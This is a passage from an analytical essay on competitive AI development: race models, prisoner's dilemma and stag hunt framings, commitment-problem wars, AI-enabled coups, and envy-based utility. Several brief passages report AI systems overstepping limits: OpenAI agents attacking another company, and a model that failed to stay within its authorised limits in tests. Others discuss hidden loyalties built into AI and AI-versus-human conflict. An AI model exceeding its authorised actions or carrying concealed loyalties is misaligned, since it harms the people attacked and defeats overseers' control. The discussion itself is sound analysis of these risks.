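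Emery and colleagues trace the danger of public information to the 2013 model's assumption that the leading team is certain to win, however small its lead. In real research, luck matters, and a company that is slightly ahead may still lose. Once luck plays a large enough part, public information often makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. But the 2022 model also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, which makes the race more dangerous. If a loser's system can also cause a disaster, everyone's safety depends on the teams that cut precautions the most, and each team is tempted to leave the precautions to others.

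### Does safety slow a team down?

Some precautions speed up a developer's work, although subtracting safety from capability treats them all as slowing it down. Customers don't want a software agent that deletes their files, and a company that releases one may lose months repairing the damage and its reputation. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that safety researchers helped to develop, also made chatbots much more useful.

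The model can allow for this. Suppose each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by only half a unit, so the team with the highest capability minus half its safety wins. Teams then gain half as much from cutting safety, and they choose twice as much of it. With *μ* and *e* equal to 1, teams in a two-team race would take no risk, and teams in a five-team race would take a risk of 60 percent instead of 80. If safety did not slow teams down at all, they would have no reason to cut it.

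This objection is strongest for faults that customers notice. A precaution against a disaster that has never happened brings in no sales and may take months. A company can therefore spend heavily on reliability and still neglect the tests that matter most to everyone else.

Waiting can also be profitable, because being first doesn't help a firm if a rival then wins with a better product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition may lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but may also lead them to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments.

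### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. People who think AI companies or governments cannot stop racing often assume that those companies or governments face this dilemma. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the assumption may be wrong, because the danger of AI changes the payoffs.

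She begins with an ordinary arms race in which building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each side should build whatever its opponent does. In the AI version, there is also a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds. Your expected payoffs are then:

| | The other side builds | The other side holds off |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
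| You hold off | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by matching the other, so neither has a reason to start building if both are holding off, or to stop alone if both are building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will turn up. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent. If the chance is above 90 percent, building is a mistake even when the other side builds.

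*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for the boundary. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a disaster and *q* the probability that whoever builds the AI causes one. Building while a rival holds off is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, so *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This boundary doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. It is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if disaster is 99 times as bad.

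These low boundaries apply to someone who counts the whole of humanity's future as lost in a disaster. They may be higher for a selfish person. One reader of the post objected that superintelligence could save a decision-maker from aging and death, and Grace lists this among the motives for moving fast. A delay that hardly matters to posterity could deprive people alive today of their chance at a very long life. In a disaster, a founder who cares only about himself would lose his few remaining decades. If winning is worth three times as much to him as those decades, he would gain by racing after a rival had stopped, as long as the risk of disaster was below 75 percent. Self-interested developers may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma when altruists with the same beliefs would not be.

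Even in a stag hunt, a developer races if it expects its rival to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the risk of a shared catastrophe cancels out of both sides' decisions, so fear of the rival dominates. That reasoning holds when the rival will build regardless and the danger is the same either way. In the left-hand column of Grace's table, for example, the chance of disaster is 50 percent whether or not you build, so only the ordinary prize affects the decision. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that the rival's conduct is not fixed, because racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain.

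*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to two states. Each can pause or go on developing superintelligence with ordinary precautions, which the paper assumes leave a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they fear losing control enough, and both race if they fear each other more, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, they may be in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Or the leading state may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the one behind races because it sees its only chance to win. The leader's caution then helps the less careful state catch up.

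Their paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, shows that self-interest can support a pause, but not that it does today. In practice, this depends on how dangerous the people in charge believe AI to be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they cannot accept falling behind a rival.

AI companies' hurry doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest, because they can misjudge their own interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another will get the treasure first, when the horses may contain soldiers instead. If companies are making a similar mistake, better information might slow them down without any change in how much they care about others.

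Grace also points out that people have slowed many valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear power and human genetic engineering. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, apparently without a treaty between them. These are counterexamples to the idea that nobody can resist a profitable technology. But no country expected another to dominate the world by cloning people, so these cases are weaker evidence of what happens when losing seems intolerable.

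### Races that go on for years

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and never learns how the others behaved. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts criticise this model for leaving out how teams adapt over time. One way to add this is evolutionary game theory, which models a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

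In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players work faster but may suffer a disaster. When the prize is many steps away, copying helps keep development safe, even if unsafe work is hard to detect. When the prize is near, copying hardly helps, because an unsafe player can win before anyone can respond.

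Suppose the prize is near and unsafe players work 1.5 times as fast. If an unsafe player's risk of disaster is above 33 percent, the players as a group do better when they are all safe. But the safe strategies spread only if the risk is above 78 percent, because two safe players have to share the prize, while an unsafe player can take all of it from a safe one. At a risk of 75 percent, the population spends 81 percent of its time in the always-unsafe state, although everyone would be better off if they were all safe. The 33 percent threshold is based only on the players' own gains and losses, so a society that also counted harm to bystanders would want safety at lower risks.

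In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a similar race in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, but unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

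Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 80 percent higher after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

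These patterns came from unplanned analyses, and the players risked only their own winnings in a short game. The experiment can't show how a company would treat a danger to the public. But the results make it plausible that people respond more strongly to a competitor pulling ahead than to a change in the size of the risk.

### Three economic models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe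 would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This may be why some executives spend billions on a technology that they warn could cause disaster.

In their model, firms also have a selfish reason to slow down. If one company can convincingly commit to moving carefully, which is difficult, its competitors should respond by slowing down, and all of them may benefit.

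In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed, or stop, at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a disaster only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other back without government help. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

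Roughly, the firms are better off keeping pace with safety research when the danger from racing outweighs the extra growth in profits. If racing would make both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster, keeping pace with safety research is more profitable once the effective risk of disaster is above about 10 percent a year. This counts only the firms' own earnings, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about losses to society would find restraint easier.

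Secrecy is dangerous here because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival has time to respond, which makes cheating more attractive. The 2013 model could not include this effect. Seeing that a rival is close may tempt a team to cut corners in a single contest, but firms in a long race need to see each other's progress to punish cheating or trust a pause.

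*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much racing speeds up AI development. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate the programming of AI and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research in all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and ignores losses to everyone else, so in the model even a purely selfish cartel would go much more slowly.

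According to Gan, the prize for beating the others must explain part of the companies' haste, because impatience and shared risk are not enough to explain it. A single owner of all three companies would accept a month's delay if it cut the accumulated risk by 0.25 percentage points. Each separate company counts only a third of the benefit, so it would need a cut three times as large, 0.75 points. At racing speed, another month would cut the risk by 8.3 points, but the companies still don't wait.

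That conclusion depends on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for about 44 percent of the extra danger by one measure, instead of 65 percent. The model is better evidence that companies could have a strong selfish interest in a common limit than of how dangerous AI will be.

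### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the company's precautions depend on its position in the race, much as a leader's safety depends on its lead in the race with public information. It is not evidence of ill will, because a company that sincerely believed its rivals were more careless could adopt the same rule.

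OpenAI's conduct later in the year points the other way. In August, after its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

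These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can stop while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI cares about others, because self-interest could also explain them. A company whose systems break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and regulatory action, and a model that ignores its limits is a poor product. The August pause was also short and came after the harm. Shelving a release gives up revenue, but it does not by itself stop a company from developing the model further where its competitors can't see.

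In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

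Executives who fear a disaster and believe they cannot slow down alone would make such appeals, but so might executives who care only about themselves. As Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy, firms may support common rules because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. The news agency ANI reported that letting outside evaluators work inside the company was the only one of Amodei's three steps that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Altman promised to match that commitment. Such inspections could help rivals trust one another, but they do not oblige anyone to slow down.

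On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much by going faster. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed share, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule that slowed them all, because its rivals would slow down less.

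## Harming rivals out of fear

A company that cuts back on safety to win a race endangers its competitors without targeting them. It could also attack them directly by sabotaging their work, persuading a government to shut them down or, in the extreme, helping to start a war. Abundance does not remove fear as a motive for such attacks, so the argument from abundance has to assume that no one can still threaten the winner.

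### Can expecting a war cause one?

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether very powerful technologies must lead to such conflicts. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that learns to run human researchers as software one day before anyone else does. If it also had machines that could build almost anything, its researchers might be working a million times faster within hours. The state could publish its method and let everyone join in, but it would then have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick to make its own researchers ten times faster still. Carl Shulman, later a co-author of the 2013 race model, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology with a private firm.

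Hanson replied in a post called "Total Tech Wars" that people can describe any new technology as a war, because each one makes some people richer and leaves others behind. He defined a total war as one in which each side believes that the other will accept nothing less than complete victory, and that whatever one side gains the other loses. Each side therefore refuses to cooperate, tolerates little dissent or luxury at home, and puts everything into growing and fighting. A side can build up its strength quietly for years and turn it into weapons only at the end.

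Hanson wrote that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Suppose one of two competing companies becomes convinced the other means to destroy it. The first company stops sharing research, lures away the other's suppliers and asks the army for help. The second company had no hostile plans, but it now has good reason to do the same, and the first company's belief has come true.

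Hanson thought that people are too quick to see technology as a total war. Governments have wasted a lot of money on races they had little chance of winning, and they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of coming second. Most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely hurt anyone much by spending what they have won. Hanson hoped that AI firms would likewise seek profits and let themselves depend on one another. But he accepted that if you had enough reason to think powerful people saw the technology as a total war, you might have to treat it as one yourself, so one frightened developer could give all the others a motive for harm.

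### Smooth, steep or cliff

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was describing people's attitudes, when the main question was what the technology would allow. He distinguished three cases:

- Smooth: nobody can take everything, even if developers keep their discoveries to themselves.
- Steep: if developers keep their discoveries secret, one of them pulls ahead and eventually dominates the rest, but if they share, the leader has only a small part of the total and cannot dominate.
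- Cliff: even if developers share everything they know, one of them will make a further discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world.

Only in the steep case can two laboratories' beliefs about each other decide whether one becomes able to dominate. Suppose they start level and work in secret, and one doubles its capability every three months and the other every four. After four years the first is 16 times as capable as the second, and after eight years 256 times. If they share their methods, they stay level. So if each expects the other to try to dominate, both will keep secrets and one will become able to dominate. If they trust each other, neither will. In the smooth case, secrecy makes too little difference to give either laboratory that ability. In the cliff case, sharing everything does not help if one laboratory then makes itself a thousand times more capable in a day.

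Yudkowsky thought that machines able to build things atom by atom were probably a steep case and that AI was a cliff. A developer could also leave a sharing agreement, he said, and keep reading what the others published while hiding its own advances. Hanson answered that nearly anything can look like a cliff to people who expect others to treat it as one, and that he had not yet seen a good argument that AI differed so much from every earlier technology. In an earlier post he had argued that the best competitor tends to get far ahead when success depends on a few crucial choices, and less far when information leaks and firms need one another's products. He believed that the transitions to farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because secrets had become harder to keep.

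In his reply, "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky insisted that having the option to take over does not mean using it to hurt anyone. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a superintelligence, a world government or a system that acts only on a large majority vote. Yudkowsky wanted some kind of singleton because he feared a world in which many parties could attack one another. They would spend enormous resources on defense, and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds near some distant star. A person may therefore seek power over everyone out of fear for other people.

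Hanson was not reassured, and wrote that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or lets you starve. Yudkowsky protested that he had attacked nobody, and that he cooperated with the rest of the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson still thought that telling the world your AI will take it over sounds like a declaration of war. He compared it to a man stepping on an ant. The man may not be trying very hard, but the ant has everything to lose, and if the man reveals his intentions and has underestimated how the ant could retaliate, he could be badly hurt.

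The comparison suggests that the three cases are incomplete. They cover who gets the option to dominate, which beliefs cannot change on a cliff. But rivals who expect the worst from a winner have a reason to attack before it wins, so beliefs can still affect whether anyone gets hurt.

### A promise the winner need not keep

Political scientists have a standard account of how this happens between states. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is destructive, there should usually be some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, which is called a commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken about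 the other.

Suppose a leading developer and its rival, each backed by a state, have 100 units of resources to divide, 10 this year and 90 later. If they fight today, the war destroys a fifth of the resources, and each side has an even chance of taking the rest. Each can therefore expect 40 units on average from fighting, so both would be better off with a peaceful split of 55 for the leader and 45 for the rival.

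Next year, however, the leader's AI will be ready, and the rival's chance of winning a war will fall to 10 percent. By then, 72 of the remaining 90 units would survive a war, so the rival could expect only 7.2 units from fighting, and the leader would have no need to offer it more. Even if the leader hands over all 10 units available this year, the rival would get only 17.2 units by waiting, so it does better to attack now, when it can expect 40.

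The leader also loses by this. It would gladly promise the rival 45 units, and might mean it, but nobody could make it keep the promise once its AI was finished. If striking first would raise the leader's chance of victory from 50 to 60 percent, it could expect 48 units instead of 40, so it may attack a rival that it believes is about to attack. This can happen even if neither side hates the other or wants more than it would have accepted in a fair bargain.

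Whether the rival has reason to fight depends on how far its chance of winning would fall. If it fell only to 45 percent, the rival could expect up to 42.4 units from waiting and would have no reason to fight. In this example, peace is possible as long as the rival's chance next year is at least about 42 percent.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to a conflict between people and AI systems. He expects commitment problems to be especially severe because AI capabilities can grow suddenly. He also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and the weapons would be new. Both points apply to human developers who use such systems against each other. His remedies include better measurement and a cap on how fast capabilities increase, which would keep shifts in power small. Human rivals have the advantage that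 both sides have cities and civilians to protect, so they can agree on what not to attack, whereas an AI system may have nothing comparable.

The example assumes that every additional unit is worth the same to the rival. If the rival's wants are satiable, abundance can reduce its fear, because it only needs to trust the leader to leave it a small share. Suppose that the prize is 1,000,000 units and that the rival's wants approach a ceiling under the earlier formula. A guaranteed 1 percent of the prize would almost fully satisfy it, while an even chance of winning a war for everything would give it only about half of its maximum utility. It should therefore wait, unless it thinks the leader is more likely than not to leave it with nothing.

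### Control over the public

A developer may fear the public as well as its competitors. Voters can elect a government that taxes the developer, breaks it up or takes it over. A head of government who controls the most powerful AI may fear losing the next election, and one who has broken the law may fear prison afterwards. Each would be safer if other people could no longer remove them from power.

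*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that a small group will use AI to seize control of a country. Political leaders, military officials and the heads of AI companies are best placed to do this. In the past, anyone seizing power or keeping it unlawfully has needed many people's help. Soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants could resign or warn the press. The report's main concern is that if AI could do these people's work, their refusal would matter much less.

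The danger is greater if the systems are loyal to particular leaders rather than the law, if someone has secretly built such a loyalty into them, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want rules that forbid AI systems to assist in a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access for several institutions so that no group gets far ahead of the rest. Grace observed that needing other people's cooperation restrains even quite bad people today, and these measures would partly replace that restraint.

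Whether such a seizure of power harms people who remain rich depends partly on what their situation is compared with. They lose their say in how they are governed, which they are entitled to and which most people value for its own sake. They also lose their protection against a ruler who later decides to take their wealth too. A developer might take this power from people whose money it does not want, simply because they could otherwise vote against it.

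Fear can also lead powerful people to accept restraints. The report argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections while nobody knows who will be able to seize power. A company head who would like to rule the world may still prefer that nobody rule it if a competitor would probably win. This reason weakens as the winner becomes easier to predict. A leader who is nearly certain of being first has little fear of a rival's coup and more to gain from attempting one.

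### What OpenAI's founders feared

Several founders of OpenAI gave fear of a rival as a reason to build powerful AI themselves. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation of messages made public largely through Elon Musk's lawsuit, begins with a May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Musk. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he suggested that a board of five people, including Musk and himself, decide how to use it when it wasn't clear what would be good for the world.

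In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. OpenAI's first answer to this danger was to spread the technology widely. Musk approved a statement that Greg Brockman, another founder, prepared for a magazine that March. It said that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

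By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars and began planning a for-profit company. According to emails published by OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He said this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.

Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, objected in an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one. They therefore thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, even though he had told them he did not want to control the final system. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation.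 They admitted that they had not pressed the matter earlier because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years. Musk ended the discussions within ten minutes.

Much like the people around Hanson's ring of power, each founder was more willing to trust himself or his friends with that power than someone else. None of these messages contains a proposal to harm DeepMind, and the founders responded by competing with it. After falling out with the others, Musk founded xAI, which added another competitor. The founders' fear that one developer would dominate thus added more teams to the race, which makes disaster more likely in most versions of the race model.

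They said their fear had limits. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that they were not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the race model's terms, he was claiming an enmity below 1.

People may also use a rival's supposed wickedness as an excuse. One reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* suspects that Musk would have found fault with whoever was ahead, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. Another found it strange that he feared Hassabis, who seems to have ordinary humanist values. The emails cannot settle this, because they show only what the founders told one another, and OpenAI published its selection while defending itself against Musk in court.

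Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back after he had put $38 million into OpenAI's early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Fear of DeepMind had helped to justify a nonprofit, and it was now part of the case for giving investors a larger role.

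On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case. The jury answered only questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations themselves (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026), so the verdict is not evidence about the founders' motives. Musk said he would appeal.

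### When nobody can fight back

A developer with an overwhelming lead has no need to attack anyone in self-defense, because it could stop any attack without effort. Hurting a rival would make it no safer, just as an adult would be no safer for hurting a toddler who threatened him. This is the best reply to the worry that developers would harm rivals out of fear, and it fits Yudkowsky's distinction between having an option and using it.

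But a lead has to be very large before fear stops mattering, because a rich winner has so much to lose. Suppose the winner has 1,000,000 units and logarithmic wants, and a defeated rival has 1,000 units. The rival also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of someday overthrowing the winner and leaving it with 1 unit. That risk lowers the winner's expected utility by about 0.014, roughly 14 times as much as giving away 1,000 units would. If the winner's wants approach a ceiling under the earlier formula, the risk lowers its expected utility about 10,000 times as much as the gift would. A winner with satiable wants therefore loses almost nothing by sharing but still has nearly as much reason to fear losing everything.

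If the only way to remove the threat is to reduce the rival to 1 unit, the rival loses 6.9 in logarithmic utility. The winner with logarithmic wants will do this unless its regard for others, *a*, is more than about 1/500. The same winner needed a regard of only 1/7,000 to give 1,000 units to people who posed no threat. A developer that cares enough about others to give generously to people who pose no threat could therefore still do severe harm to a rival it fears.

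A larger lead also lets the winner protect itself more gently. If it can build a perfect defense using 1,000 units, it can be just as safe without ruining anyone, and a regard of about 1/7,000 is again enough for it to choose the defense. But the defense might itself be harmful if it consists of constantly watching everyone and forbidding them to build anything powerful.

The United States was in a somewhat similar position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and could expect the Soviet Union to build them too. It did not attack, although waiting meant losing its advantage. This is some evidence that fear of a future rival need not lead to war. But the American arsenal was small at first, a war would have been very costly, and the government had to answer to voters and allies. A developer with transformative AI might face none of these restraints.

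The theory of war gives no reason to expect the weaker side to be safe when the gap in power is extreme. Goldstein excludes such cases from his analysis because the stronger side's losses in a conflict fall towards nothing as the gap widens, and people do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. A winner this strong has no reason to harm others out of fear, though it would lose almost nothing by harming them.

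Unless a developer reaches that position in a single leap, there will first be a period when rivals can see what is coming and can still do something about it. Both sides are probably most afraid during this period. Slower progress lengthens it, which gives rivals more time to attack but also more time to inspect one another's work and agree on terms. If one developer jumps ahead overnight, the others have no time to attack or negotiate, and what happens to them depends on how much that developer cares about them.

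## Spite and the wish to be ahead of others

A developer that has won and fears nobody could still want other people to have less. The fourth premise of the argument from abundance is that the developer does not want this. In the earlier formula, a developer that enjoys other people's losses has a negative *a*.

People use the word "spite" for at least four different wishes. A founder who hopes that a competitor's laboratory will burn down may enjoy other people's misfortunes, and would be just as pleased if the laboratory were a stranger's. He may envy the competitor for being richer, and lose interest once they are equal. He may want to be first in his field, and not mind how the competitor falls behind. Or he may want revenge on a competitor who once cheated him, while wishing everyone else well. Biologists use the word differently. W. D. Hamilton called behavior spiteful if it reduces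 the reproductive success of both the animal that does it and the animal that suffers it, whatever either feels.

Only the founder who enjoys misfortune in general has a negative *a* towards everybody. Revenge, like the resentment in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, is aimed at particular people. A vengeful winner therefore mainly endangers its enemies, although a founder who blames a whole country for trying to stop him may want revenge on millions of people. Envy and the wish to be first depend on comparisons with others, so they need a different formula.

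### Ahead and behind

The best-known formula of this kind comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two people, the utility of person *i* is

*U* = *x*ᵢ − *α* × max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *β* × max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

Here *x*ᵢ is the person's own money and *x*ⱼ is the other person's. The number *α* measures how much the person minds being behind, and *β* how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that *β* is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with a *β* of 0.5 doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to a poorer person. Someone with an *α* of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to destroy $1.25 of the other person's money.

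Suppose a company has $100 billion, its rival has $300 billion, and the company can spend $10 billion to destroy $100 billion of the rival's wealth. Later the company wins the race and has $1,000 billion, while the rival still has $300 billion. The table shows how the same attack would change the company's utility in each situation.

| Company's position | Utility before | Utility after | Change |
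|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, *α* = 0.5 | 0 | 35 | +35 |
| Ahead, *β* = 0.25 | 825 | 792.5 | −32.5 |
| Ahead, *β* = 0 | 1,000 | 990 | −10 |
| Ahead, *β* = −0.25 | 1,175 | 1,187.5 | +12.5 |

While the company is behind, it gains by attacking even though it ends up poorer. At this price it would spend about $22 billion, stopping when both had about $78 billion. Once it is ahead, it has no reason to destroy anything unless *β* is negative, which means that it enjoys being further ahead. In the example, *β* must be below −1/9 for the attack to be worth its cost.

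An envious developer is therefore dangerous mostly before it wins. Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people enjoy being better off than others (a negative *β*), but left them out of their model because such people have almost no effect on the results of the experiments it was meant to explain. That reason does not apply to a winner whose decisions nobody else can reverse.

### First by how much?

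A positional good is something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. Examples include the title of world's richest person and supreme political power. Surveys suggest that pay is partly positional. In a study of roughly 10,000 people in Britain by Clark and Oswald, cited by Fehr and Schmidt, people were less satisfied with their jobs when similar workers could expect to earn more, other things being equal. In a 1998 survey by Solnick and Hemenway, about half of the respondents would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000.

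These answers don't show that people enjoy being far ahead, since someone might choose the $50,000 only to avoid being $100,000 behind. In a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, which Fehr and Schmidt also cite, subjects strongly disliked getting less than another person, and many also disliked getting more, though less strongly. The wish for position may therefore be mostly a wish not to be behind, which victory would satisfy.

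For those who do enjoy being ahead, it matters how they measure their lead. Suppose a winner has 1,000,000 units of wealth and the rest of humanity combined has 1. If the winner gives away 1,000 units, it is still first, and the gap shrinks by only 0.2 percent. But it goes from being a million times as rich as everyone else to about 1,000 times as rich. A winner who wants to be first, or to have a large gap, would lose little by giving away the tiny share that Bostrom thought would be enough for everyone, but one who cares about the ratio has a strong reason to refuse, and an even stronger reason to stop others from getting richer on their own.

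Power is harder to share than wealth. A winner that wants to rule can let other people get rich, but it cannot let them gain the power to overrule it. And if two developers both insist on being first, no amount of growth can satisfy both.

### Preferring disaster to defeat

Armstrong and colleagues' race model excludes teams with an enmity above 1, meaning those that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They pictured such teams as hating each other, but judging by the Fehr–Schmidt function, envy can also lead to this preference.

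Suppose that the winner of a race gets 1,000 units, the loser gets 10, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. For a team with an *α* of 0.5 and a *β* of 0, losing is worth 10 − 0.5 × 990, or −485, while a disaster is worth 0. Its enmity is about 1.5. If both teams in a two-team race have these values, don't know their capabilities and have a *μ* of 1, the race model's formula gives a 66 percent chance of disaster, compared with 50 percent when enmity is 1. Unlike an ordinary competitor, a team like this would gain by making the winner's system fail if it were sure to lose, so it might cause a disaster on purpose.

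With these payoffs, a team would prefer disaster if its *α* were above about 0.01, a threshold that seems far too low. One reason is that the example ignores what the team already has. If its founder would also lose something he values at 1,000 units in a disaster, such as his life, *α* would have to be above about 1. Fehr and Schmidt think that some people have an *α* as high as 4, but they admit it may not be fully realistic to assume that people mind every extra dollar of inequality equally. A founder with 10 units may not mind a rival having 1,000 units much more than a rival having 500.

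People do accept a loss to leave someone else worse off when little is at stake. Fehr and Schmidt report that people often reject low offers in the ultimatum game, leaving both players with nothing, even when the sums are fairly large. But these players are giving up a small windfall, and they may be punishing an unfair proposal. A founder who risked his life to destroy a rival's AI would stand to lose much more.

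### Paying to destroy other people's money

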